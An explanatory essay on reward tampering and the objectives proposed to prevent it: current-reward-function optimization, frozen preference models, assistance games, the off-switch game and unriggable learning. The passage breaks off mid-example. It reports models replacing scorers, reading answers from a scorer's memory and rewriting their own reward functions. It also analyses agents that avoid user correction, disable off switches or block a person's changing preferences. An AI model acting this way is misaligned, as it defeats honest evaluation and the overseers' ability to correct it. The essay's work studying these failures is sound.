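# Uninfluenceable and current-reward-function objectives: do they assume a fixed human value?

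## Reward tampering and how causal influence diagrams describe it

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by giving it a numerical reward for its actions and, over many rounds, making the actions that brought more reward more likely. Reward tampering occurs when the agent gets a higher reward by interfering with the process that produces the reward, without doing the job its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for a clean floor could cover its dirt sensor or rewrite the code that turns the sensor's reading into a reward.

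For many jobs, nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so developers build it from human feedback, such as ratings of the agent's work, comparisons of two attempts, or corrections. A person is then part of the process that produces the reward, and the agent can gain by changing the person's answers or the person. Researchers have proposed several kinds of agent that would gain nothing by doing this. Some score every future outcome with the current reward function. Others treat what the person wants as an unknown fact to learn about, or use the reward function the person would have arrived at if the AI had not interfered. Each design keeps something fixed when the feedback changes. It is less clear whether these designs also assume a definite, fixed fact about what the person wants, and what happens to them if there is no such fact.

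Much of the vocabulary for discussing reward tampering comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They described the problem in a common formal language and analyzed what each proposed agent would have a reason to influence.

### Decision processes and two reward functions

The usual model of a reinforcement learning agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here, and they do not change over time. Each state has a reward, and the agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

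The contents of the state depend on the agent's task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough. For an agent that deals with the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest thinking of the state as that of the entire universe, as physics conceives of it. This state includes the computer that calculates the reward and the person who gives the feedback, and the agent's actions can affect both.

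In textbook reinforcement learning, the designer assigns rewards to states so that collecting the most reward means completing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish two reward functions. The *implemented reward function* computes the agent's reward at a given moment. It is typically a program on a nearby computer, and it can change between steps. The *intended reward function* would reward exactly what the user wants.

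The reward the agent receives and the reward that would match the user's wishes use the same formula R with different settings. In state Sₜ, at time t, the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the setting in force at that time. The reward that would match the user's wishes is R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ has no time index. Reward tampering is possible because the next setting, Θₜ₊₁, depends on the agent's action as well as on Θₜ, Θ∗ (since the user makes corrections) and the state of the world.

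Users also change reward functions on purpose, so a change in the implemented function isn't tampering just because the agent had some part in it. The definition must also include the conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one. Usually these include that the agent leaves the source code alone and doesn't interfere with the feedback. An agent tampers when it influences the implemented function by breaking such a condition. So nobody can identify tampering from a bare decision process, in which the reward program is just another part of the environment. Someone first has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and how it may properly change.

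### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, its objective and everything between them. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for what the agent maximises (here, the rewards) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally influence the second. Dotted arrows run only into squares and show what information the agent has when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop. Each circle and diamond has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes pointing to it. The agent's policy determines the distribution for each square and can depend only on the information shown by the dotted arrows into that square.

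In a diagram of a decision process with three states, state S₁ and action A₁ both point to S₂, and S₂ and A₂ both point to S₃. Each state also points to its own reward, and dotted arrows run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂.

We draw these diagrams to find out what the agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if changing that variable is a means to more reward (Everitt and colleagues mostly write "instrumental goal"). The agent's action must be able to change the variable, and the variable must be able to change the reward. In the diagram, the variable must therefore lie on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from a decision to a reward. Without such a path there is no control incentive, however capable the agent is. This makes the method attractive, because a clever enough agent may get past locks and encryption, but it has no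 reason to try if it has no incentive.

Sometimes every path from a variable to the reward runs through one of the agent's own later decisions. The variable then matters only for what the agent can learn from it, so the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative about something else. For example, wiping a foggy thermometer only helps someone learn the temperature. Value-learning agents depend on this weaker result because they need to learn from human feedback without having a reason to distort it.

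The path rule can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and the actual probabilities may involve no dependence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an implemented reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. An agent gains nothing by altering it, even though the diagram contains a path through it. They therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. A missing arrow is a much stronger statement, since it rules out any influence of that kind in the world itself. Safety results of this sort therefore depend on whether the modeller was right to leave those arrows out.

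When the implemented reward function has its own nodes in the diagram, two kinds of path lead from the first action to the next reward. In A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent changes the state of the world, and the reward depends on the new state. In A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the agent changes the reward function itself. Users care about the state of the world and rarely about how the reward function is set, so they want the agent to use only the first path.

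### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use one toy example throughout the paper. It is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a part of the board called the goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

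The version with tampering puts the reward function on the board as well. Two squares hold two parameters, and the reward at each step is now

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either −1 or +1 and toggles when the agent stands on its square. Another square represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented function starts out reversed, so it rewards rocks. The user is counting on the agent not to avoid the user's square and not to step on the parameter squares.

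The published board has one diamond and two rocks. Supposing the agent can get all three into the goal area, the arithmetic for each step spent with the goal area filled to best effect goes like this:

| Parameters | Best contents of the goal area | Reward the agent receives | Reward under the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: rocks +1, diamonds −1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| After a visit to the user: rocks −1, diamonds +1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
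| After tampering: both +1 | everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually receive, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Only the diamond parameter starts at −1, so the agent needs to step onto that parameter's square just once, and in all but very short episodes the extra reward exceeds what it loses by making the detour.

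The middle row shows why the user's correction offers little protection. Visiting the user cuts the agent's best reward from 2 to 1, so even an agent that could never reach the parameter squares would get more reward by avoiding the user and keeping its mistaken reward function. An agent that has visited the user can also still toggle the rock parameter afterwards. Neither behaviour is a malfunction, because the agent is maximising what its designers told it to maximise. A more accurate model of the board only makes it better at this.

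### Tampering with the input

An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and feed it false information. Reward functions seldom have direct access to the world and instead use observations, such as a camera image or a position reading. The agent may be able to influence how those observations relate to the facts. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. The extreme case is the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau (2011), in which an agent encloses itself and its reward function in an environment it has made and so controls all the reward function's inputs.

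There is also a rocks-and-diamonds version of this, in which the agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Two special squares let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, and the fakes move with the agent, like pictures stuck on a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. In the diagram, the tampering path runs from the action to the relation between world and observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

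Some changes in that relation are legitimate, such as when a robot turns its head and gets a different picture. The agent is tampering when it pushes the relation outside the range the user intended. Tampering also differs from *gaming*, in which the agent reaches an unwanted state that a badly written reward function rewards highly. A gaming agent need not interfere with the reward function or its sensors.

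Even when the agent's view is doctored, the diamond has a real location on the board, so there is a fact for the agent's beliefs to track. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, relies on this by computing the reward from the agent's belief about the state of the world and using observations to keep that belief accurate. In the gridworld, the agent starts with a clean lens and can clean it again later (a fifth fake wipes off all the others). To predict its future observations well, it has to track where the real diamonds are, and a reward function can use that estimate. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going.

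### Cases since 2025

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Their closest example to a real case was Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more likes. Their judgement about capability is now out of date for agents whose reward comes from a computer program.

Some of the clearest examples are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of programming-contest problems. The model replaced the program that evaluated its solutions with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial solution to every problem. This is very close to stepping on the parameter square. On another task, where o3 was supposed to write fast code for a graphics processor, it took the correct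 answer from the scoring program's memory and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to measure the code's speed. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function there.

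These cases fit the diagrams less neatly than they seem to. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its score on a METR test. It probably picked up the habit in training, where similar tricks did bring reward. So the path from action to reward existed in training but not during the test. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that keeps learning in the same world that contains its reward process, and they consider only the objective its designers give it, not what a trained system ends up pursuing. A tamper-proof objective would remove one source of the habit, but there could be others.

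In a 2024 experiment that came closer to the literal case, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened less than one per cent of the time and notes how artificial the training was.

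The evidence for input tampering is thinner. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a well-known set of safety gridworlds. In one, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and standing on a certain square makes them all look watered to the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini collected an average observed reward of 13.26, compared with 3.41 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, their prompts never told the models what the task was, so a model that stood on the square may not have known it was cheating.

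Much of what people now report as cheating isn't tampering. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes coding models that searched a project's history for the published fix, which gets them the answer without altering the scorer. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for such behaviour attempted some form of cheating, with no clear trend as capability rose. It suspects that training methods have a lot to do with the differences between models. In December 2026 the testing firm Gray Swan published cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Those rates include tampering with the scorer along with other shortcuts.

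### What lies behind human feedback

In nearly all of these cases, the right answer doesn't depend on the scorer. Tampering with the scorer doesn't change how fast the code runs or whether the tomatoes are wet. An engineer who discovers the tampering can repair the scorer and run the test again.

The diagrams treat human feedback the same way. Θ∗, the setting that matches what the user wants, influences the user's corrections much as the board influences what the camera records. Arrows lead from Θ∗ towards the implemented reward function, and none lead into Θ∗. This is harmless in the gridworld because Everitt and colleagues stipulated that the user wants diamonds and that a visit to the user square always installs that preference. They list the restriction among their assumptions, stating that the agent is there to learn "a fixed, intended task".

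The assumption of a fixed human value can fail for real people in two ways. Someone may give opposite answers to the same question when it is worded differently, with no reason to think either wording captures what they want more accurately. What a person wants may also change over the years an AI works for them, partly because of what the AI does. If there is still a fact about what the person wants, a *latent value* that their answers reflect more or less accurately, then manipulated feedback is distorted evidence about that value, and an agent could in principle correct for the distortion. If there is no such fact, the node Θ∗ represents nothing. That also undermines the definition of tampering, which relied on the conditions under which the implemented reward function would come to match the intended one.

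## The view that outcomes should be scored by the present reward function

A designer who doubts that Θ∗ refers to anything can leave it out of the agent's objective. The agent then scores every future it considers with the reward function in force when it plans. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization in their paper on reward tampering.

This view is attractive because it requires little of designers. They have to supply a reward function and a way of replacing it, but they needn't specify what people really want or how people's answers go wrong. The user may have been confused when they chose the present function, and may choose another next week, but the agent always scores outcomes using only the function in force at the time. The agent also has nothing to gain by rigging next week's function, because that function plays no part in scoring today's plan.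 If the idea works, it protects against tampering without requiring anyone to decide whether a person has one true set of values.

### From the Gödel machine to the 2016 proof

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied a similar rule to the Gödel machine, a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. (In this literature, a utility function plays the same role as a reward function.) The code includes the utility function, so the proof could use either the old function or the new one. Schmidhuber chose the old one, so the machine simulates the futures that could follow a rewrite and scores them all with its current function.

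Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to reach a goal that it continues to pursue. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that work out utility from their own record of actions and observations instead of receiving it as a signal, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled agents whose actions can change their own programs. Bill Hibbard then proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that his agent would not change its utility function. The agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and changing its utility function never counts as an improvement under the current one.

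Hibbard showed that one of the agent's optimal policies leaves the utility function alone, which allows for other, equally good policies that don't. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) strengthened this result by describing an agent whose optimal policies are all essentially free of self-modification. In the paper's model, each action consists of a move in the world plus a choice of utility function for the next step, so the agent can install any utility function whenever it likes.

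Their example of what goes wrong without such a design is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command in place of a move, it can make its utility function always return 1. It then only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back. An agent that scored the future with its original function would not send the command, because that function rewards winning at chess and a program with constant utility has no reason to win.

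The proof requires the agent to score the future with its current utility function and to predict how a modification would change its own later behaviour. An agent that doesn't make this prediction expects to keep playing good chess after sending the command, so it sees no harm in sending it. This looked like a fault in 2016, but five years later Everitt and Marcus Hutter, with different co-authors, found a use for it.

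### Changing one index

At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last time step. Each state gets its score from the function in force when that state arrives. A current-RF agent instead maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

So R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where t is the time of the state and k is the time of planning. Θₖ is already set when the agent picks its action at time k, so no action can influence it. Later reward functions, which the agent could influence, no longer appear in the sum.

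The drawback is that the agent's objective may change from one step to the next. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks, an agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency*, because the agent doesn't go on to follow the plan that is best by its present objective. A designer has to choose whether the agent should take such changes into account when it plans.

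A *TI-considering* agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) predicts that it will serve later reward functions at later steps, so it plans around its own future actions much as it would around another player's. Its current action can therefore affect reward indirectly, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, with Θ₁ still scoring the outcome. The agent gets nothing from Θ₂ directly, but Θ₂ determines its next action, and it scores higher under Θ₁ if that action also serves Θ₁.

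A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will use its current reward function to choose all its later actions. In the diagram of its objective, Θ₂ no longer leads to A₂, so the agent has no reason to influence Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

The choice makes a large difference in the gridworld. Each score below is for one step with the goal area filled to best effect, using the starting reward function, which gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds.

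| What the agent does first | What it will really gather afterwards | Score a TI-considering agent expects | Score a TI-ignoring agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the function as it is | two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 | two rocks and a diamond | 1 | 2 |
| Visits the user | one diamond | −1 | 2 |

The TI-considering agent gathers rocks and keeps away from the user and the parameter squares. The 2016 proof supported building this kind of agent. It won't tamper with its reward function, but it also won't let the user correct it.

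The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather two rocks whatever happens to the parameters, so it has no preference among the three rows and takes the shortest route to the rocks. On the published board, that route crosses the user's square, where the agent is corrected, and it then gathers diamonds as the user intended. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the better choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's freedom to make changes.

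The training algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if no one deliberately chooses between them. SARSA, a standard learning method, estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, and some variants may produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning estimates that value as if the agent will take the best available action at every later step, which may make an agent TI-ignoring.

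### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues set out three assumptions that justify the arrows missing from these diagrams.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or machines could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it was inclined to cooperate. The function also has to be *uninformative*, so that the agent can't learn from it how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might change the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Finally, it has to be *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world regardless of which reward function will be in force later. A function that gave points for having a particular successor would restore the incentive to change it.

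| Result | Private | Uninformative | State-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TI-considering agent's only reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it | needed | needed | needed |
| A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the reward function at all | needed | not needed | needed |

The TI-ignoring agent does not need the second assumption because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions, and so expects to learn nothing from them.

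The result for TI-ignoring agents doesn't depend on Θ∗. Everitt and colleagues leave it out of the diagram for simplicity, and the argument would hold even if Θ∗ referred to nothing. We need Θ∗ only to say that diamonds were the right thing to gather. So this view works as claimed for a reward function stored in a computer. It needs a definite function at each moment, but the functions at different moments needn't have anything in common.

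### Freezing a model of a person

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, extended the idea from computer programs to people's preferences. Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward from clicks. The designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. In the diagram, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinion.

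To isolate the second route, they ask how likely the user would be to click on the default post if some other post had already changed the user's opinion and nothing else were different. If the user would be more likely to click, the system has a control incentive over the user's opinion.

Their remedy is to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and compute the reward from the frozen model. The system is then rewarded for showing posts the user would have clicked on before it started work. Its posts may still change the user's opinion, but the new opinion no longer affects the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that this is the same approach as current-RF optimization, since both score future outcomes with a copy of something that may have changed by then.

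The approach is close to common practice. Developers often train a reward model on people's judgements and then train an AI system to score well on it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that this can be interpreted as scoring everything by the preferences people had when they gave the judgements.

### People act on what they want

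A reward function in a computer only produces a number for the agent, whereas a person's preferences also determine their behavior. Someone who comes to like running goes out more and buys different food. If an AI system's reward depends on any of this behavior, it depends on the new preference.

In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the person's preferences to the next state of the world, which the privacy assumption had ruled out. If Θ now stands for the person's preferences, there is a path A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃. Every state is still scored with Θ₁, but Θ₂ now affects which state occurs. Freezing removed the arrow from later preferences to the reward, but the agent can still affect the reward by changing the person's preferences and, through them, the person's behaviour.

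The other assumptions don't fit people well either. A change in someone's preferences is often evidence about the world, as when a colleague suddenly stops wanting to eat in the canteen. People also care about what they will come to want, so their preferences aren't purely state-based. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such preferences.

### The cook and the onions

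One of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows where the reopened path leads. It uses a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and make soup. A human cook works with a robot. Each soup needs three onions in a pot and one plate to serve it on, and is worth 25 points. The cook cares about points and also about which job they do themselves. Their reward is

points scored + θ × (onions the cook delivers) + (1 − θ) × (plates the cook delivers),

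where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The cook comes to like whatever they do. Putting an onion in a pot moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

Suppose θ starts at 0, so the cook likes serving soup and gets no enjoyment from handling onions. The cook wanders to the far corner of the kitchen, where the onions are, finds nothing interesting and turns back. Dropping an onion into a pot on the way would take almost no effort and would help the score. If the cook does this, θ rises to ½, and each onion and each plate is then worth half a point to them. Since a soup takes three onions and one plate, the onion job brings 1.5 points of enjoyment per soup and the plate job brings 0.5. As long as the team's score is the same either way, the cook will want to handle the onions and leave the plates to the robot.

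The robot still scores with θ = 0. By that function, a soup is worth 26 when the cook serves it and 25 when the cook has only supplied the onions, so the robot loses a point on every soup after the switch. In a long enough game, these losses exceed what one onion could have contributed, and the robot's best plan is to stop the cook from picking up the onion or reaching the pot. Left alone, the cook would have grown to like onions more and more, until each soup was worth nearly 28 to them.

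In Carroll and colleagues' example, the robot keeps using the cook's initial preferences for the whole game. A current-RF robot, which updates its function at each step, would have the same reason to interfere, because θ is still 0 when the cook reaches for the onion and both robots use the same function at that moment. If the block succeeds, the cook's preferences don't change, so the update leaves the function as it was.

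If the cook gets an onion into a pot despite the robot, the robot's incentive reverses. It now scores outcomes with θ = ½, and by that function the cook is better off handling onions. One plate would lower θ to ¼, where the two jobs are worth the same to the cook (0.75 per soup), and a second plate would make the cook favor serving again. So the robot now has a reason to keep the cook away from the plates. Which of the cook's tastes the robot protects depends on whether one onion went into a pot.

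Making the robot TI-ignoring doesn't help. The one mistake a TI-ignoring agent is designed to make is assuming that all its *own* later actions will follow today's reward function. That was enough in the gridworld, because nothing else on the board acted on the reward function. In the kitchen the cook acts too. The cook's next move is part of how the world behaves, and nothing in the design makes the robot mispredict it. A robot that plans to serve θ = 0 forever, and is good at predicting cooks, will still see that the onion leads to fewer plates, so better prediction makes it more likely to interfere.

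### What a defender can say

The theorem still holds if Θ means the robot's reward program, which is still private and which the robot still has no reason to edit. But the cook's preferences are then part of the state of the world. The robot's job is to change that state, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will leave the preferences alone.

A better reply limits the design to systems whose reward depends only on what the system itself does. In the *Agent Incentives* example, once the designers have frozen the user's preferences, the reward depends only on the posts, so the user's later opinions can't affect it. This protection works in that diagram, where the user only clicks. It weakens when the user can also leave the site, come back more often or recommend it to friends, because then a changed opinion affects how many posts the system can show. The restriction also excludes assistants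 that work alongside people, where the reward depends on what they get done together.

Defenders can also point out that users can correct the robot. A cook who is tired of being blocked can install a reward function that penalises blocking, and a TI-ignoring robot has no reason to resist. This is a good answer for interference that people notice and dislike. It works less well in the kitchen example, because the cook has never tried the onion job and doesn't miss it. Being blocked lowers the cook's present score only a little, but the larger loss is of something they don't yet want.

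Some people want their present preferences protected. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A TI-considering assistant would follow her earlier request, and a TI-ignoring one would follow the later one. Choosing either design settles the conflict in advance, without considering which request has the better claim.

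Farquhar and colleagues give the most developed reply, applying the freeze to the agent's forecasts as well as its scoring. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's preferences would belong to the delicate part. When the agent plans, it predicts what each action would achieve if the delicate part didn't respond to it. In the kitchen, the robot would predict that the cook drops off the onion and goes happily back to the plates. The onion then adds to the score with no offsetting loss, so the robot has no reason to block the cook.

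Their example has an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would still be there after the push, so it sees no benefit in pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it notices that the short way is clear and takes it. The agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

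This does close the path in the kitchen, but the robot then plans with a forecast that its designers know to be false. If the cook has come to like onions, the robot may go to fetch some just as the cook does the same. Farquhar and colleagues recommend holding the delicate part fixed only as a rule of thumb for cases where it will change relatively little, and the most concerning cases are not of that kind. They also offer versions that forecast how the delicate part would develop without the agent's influence, but these require some way of knowing how it would develop.

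An agent with no incentive to change something can still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues' method is therefore safe only for things that have *stability*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change them is unlikely to harm them. They tested the method in a simulated recommender system in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Holding preferences fixed in the scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. In the ice-cream example, they could check the agent's behaviour against a score that took off 11 points for pushing someone into the river. They had no such score for the recommender, because they didn't know what a good outcome for the users' preferences would be.

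## The view that human value is a fixed unknown to be learned

Unlike current-RF optimization, *direct learning* gives the agent a reason to find out what a person wants. It puts the intended reward function, Θ∗, into the agent's objective and treats it as a fact the agent doesn't know. The agent's reward then depends on what the person wants, and ratings, corrections and choices matter only as evidence of what that is.

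If human value is a fact the agent can't alter, the agent can gain only by learning what it is. Distorting its own estimate of that value doesn't help.

### The argument from uncertainty

The best-known advocate of this view is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour, which includes commands, requests and even doing nothing.

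Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a machine's uncertainty about which of several reward functions is right matters when more evidence about the person's preferences may arrive. Simply maximising the average of the reward functions then goes wrong, because the machine has a reason to look for that evidence and to keep its options open until it comes. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, Russell accepts that the machine can maximise the average, and it then acts just like a machine with a known objective.

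*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) had already made this precise as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour.) Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. It learns to serve the human's desires without taking them on, so if the human wants coffee, the robot learns to fetch them some but doesn't want any itself.

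In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot considers every θ equally likely. If it had to act without watching the human, it would use the average, θ = ½, and make 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50. Now suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, two paperclips when it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its average for θ falls to ⅙, so it makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, also for an expected reward of 75. If it sees one of each, it still makes 50 of each and expects 50. Averaged over the three cases, its expected reward rises from 50 to about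 67.

The human also has a reason to make their behaviour informative. At θ = 0.49 they slightly prefer staples and would make two if working alone. But if the robot responds by making 90 staples, the reward is 45.9, whereas 50 of each would give 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 but gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach and not merely demonstrate.

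The same reasoning can give a robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action only when U is at least 0, so proposing it is never worse than either alternative.

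Suppose the robot thinks there is a ¾ chance that the action is worth 10 and a ¼ chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 2.5 on average, while waiting is worth 7.5, because the human would block the action if it were worth −20. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting would add nothing. If it also thought the human might press the switch by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch.

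The result therefore depends on the human's competence as well as the robot's uncertainty. With these numbers, a human who judges correctly with probability p makes waiting worth 12.5p − 5, which exceeds 2.5 only if p is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot learns more, because it comes from the robot's uncertainty.

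### Evidence the agent can influence

A direct learner can still affect what people tell it, and Everitt and colleagues examined how it would have reason to use that influence. In their diagram, Θ∗ points to every reward and to the user-provided data, D, which the agent sees before it makes its later decisions. One path from action to reward is A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The data can affect rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, as in the foggy thermometer example. So the agent has no reason to change the data except to make it more informative about Θ∗. This result depends on much the same three assumptions as the current-RF results, with the user's data in place of the implemented reward function.

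In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and no rocks, or the reverse. Anything it puts in the goal area then has an expected reward of 0. If it first visits the user and learns which they want, it can earn 1 per step with the diamond or 2 with the two rocks, an average of 1.5. So a direct learner, unlike a standard agent, goes to the user as soon as it can if it trusts the user's answer. It ignores sources it considers unreliable.

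But the agent could use unacceptable means to get more informative data. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Nothing in the diagram rules this out, since interrogation may well produce better data.

Any protection against interrogation comes from the initial probabilities the designer gives the agent, not from the structure of the objective. A defender can reply that people hate being interrogated, so interrogation has low value under Θ∗, and an agent that gives enough weight to this possibility will ask politely or not at all. But that depends on what the agent believes at the start, when it knows least about the person and has most to gain from finding out. The harm of an interrogation may also be brief compared with the years over which the agent can use the answers.

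### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Calling feedback "evidence" doesn't guarantee that an agent treats it that way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two tests for whether it does. The paper studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, so their actions can affect what they learn.

A reward-learning process, ρ, takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability for each reward function R. The process is *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities come entirely from the agent's beliefs about its environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that for every R and h

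P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over all μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The environment determines the reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent's actions don't appear in η.

The other test concerns the average. For each history, let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the process gives them. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point h′ that the agent has reached,

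the sum over all complete histories h of P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may learn a great deal, but it can't choose a policy that shifts the expected result. Every uninfluenceable process passes this test, because nobody can expect honest evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If they could, they should have moved their beliefs already.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1.

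Suppose first that the parents always agree, and the child thinks it equally likely that both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the right career is already a fact about the child's world and either parent will reveal it. Before asking, the expected reward function is half banker and half doctor, whichever parent the child plans to ask.

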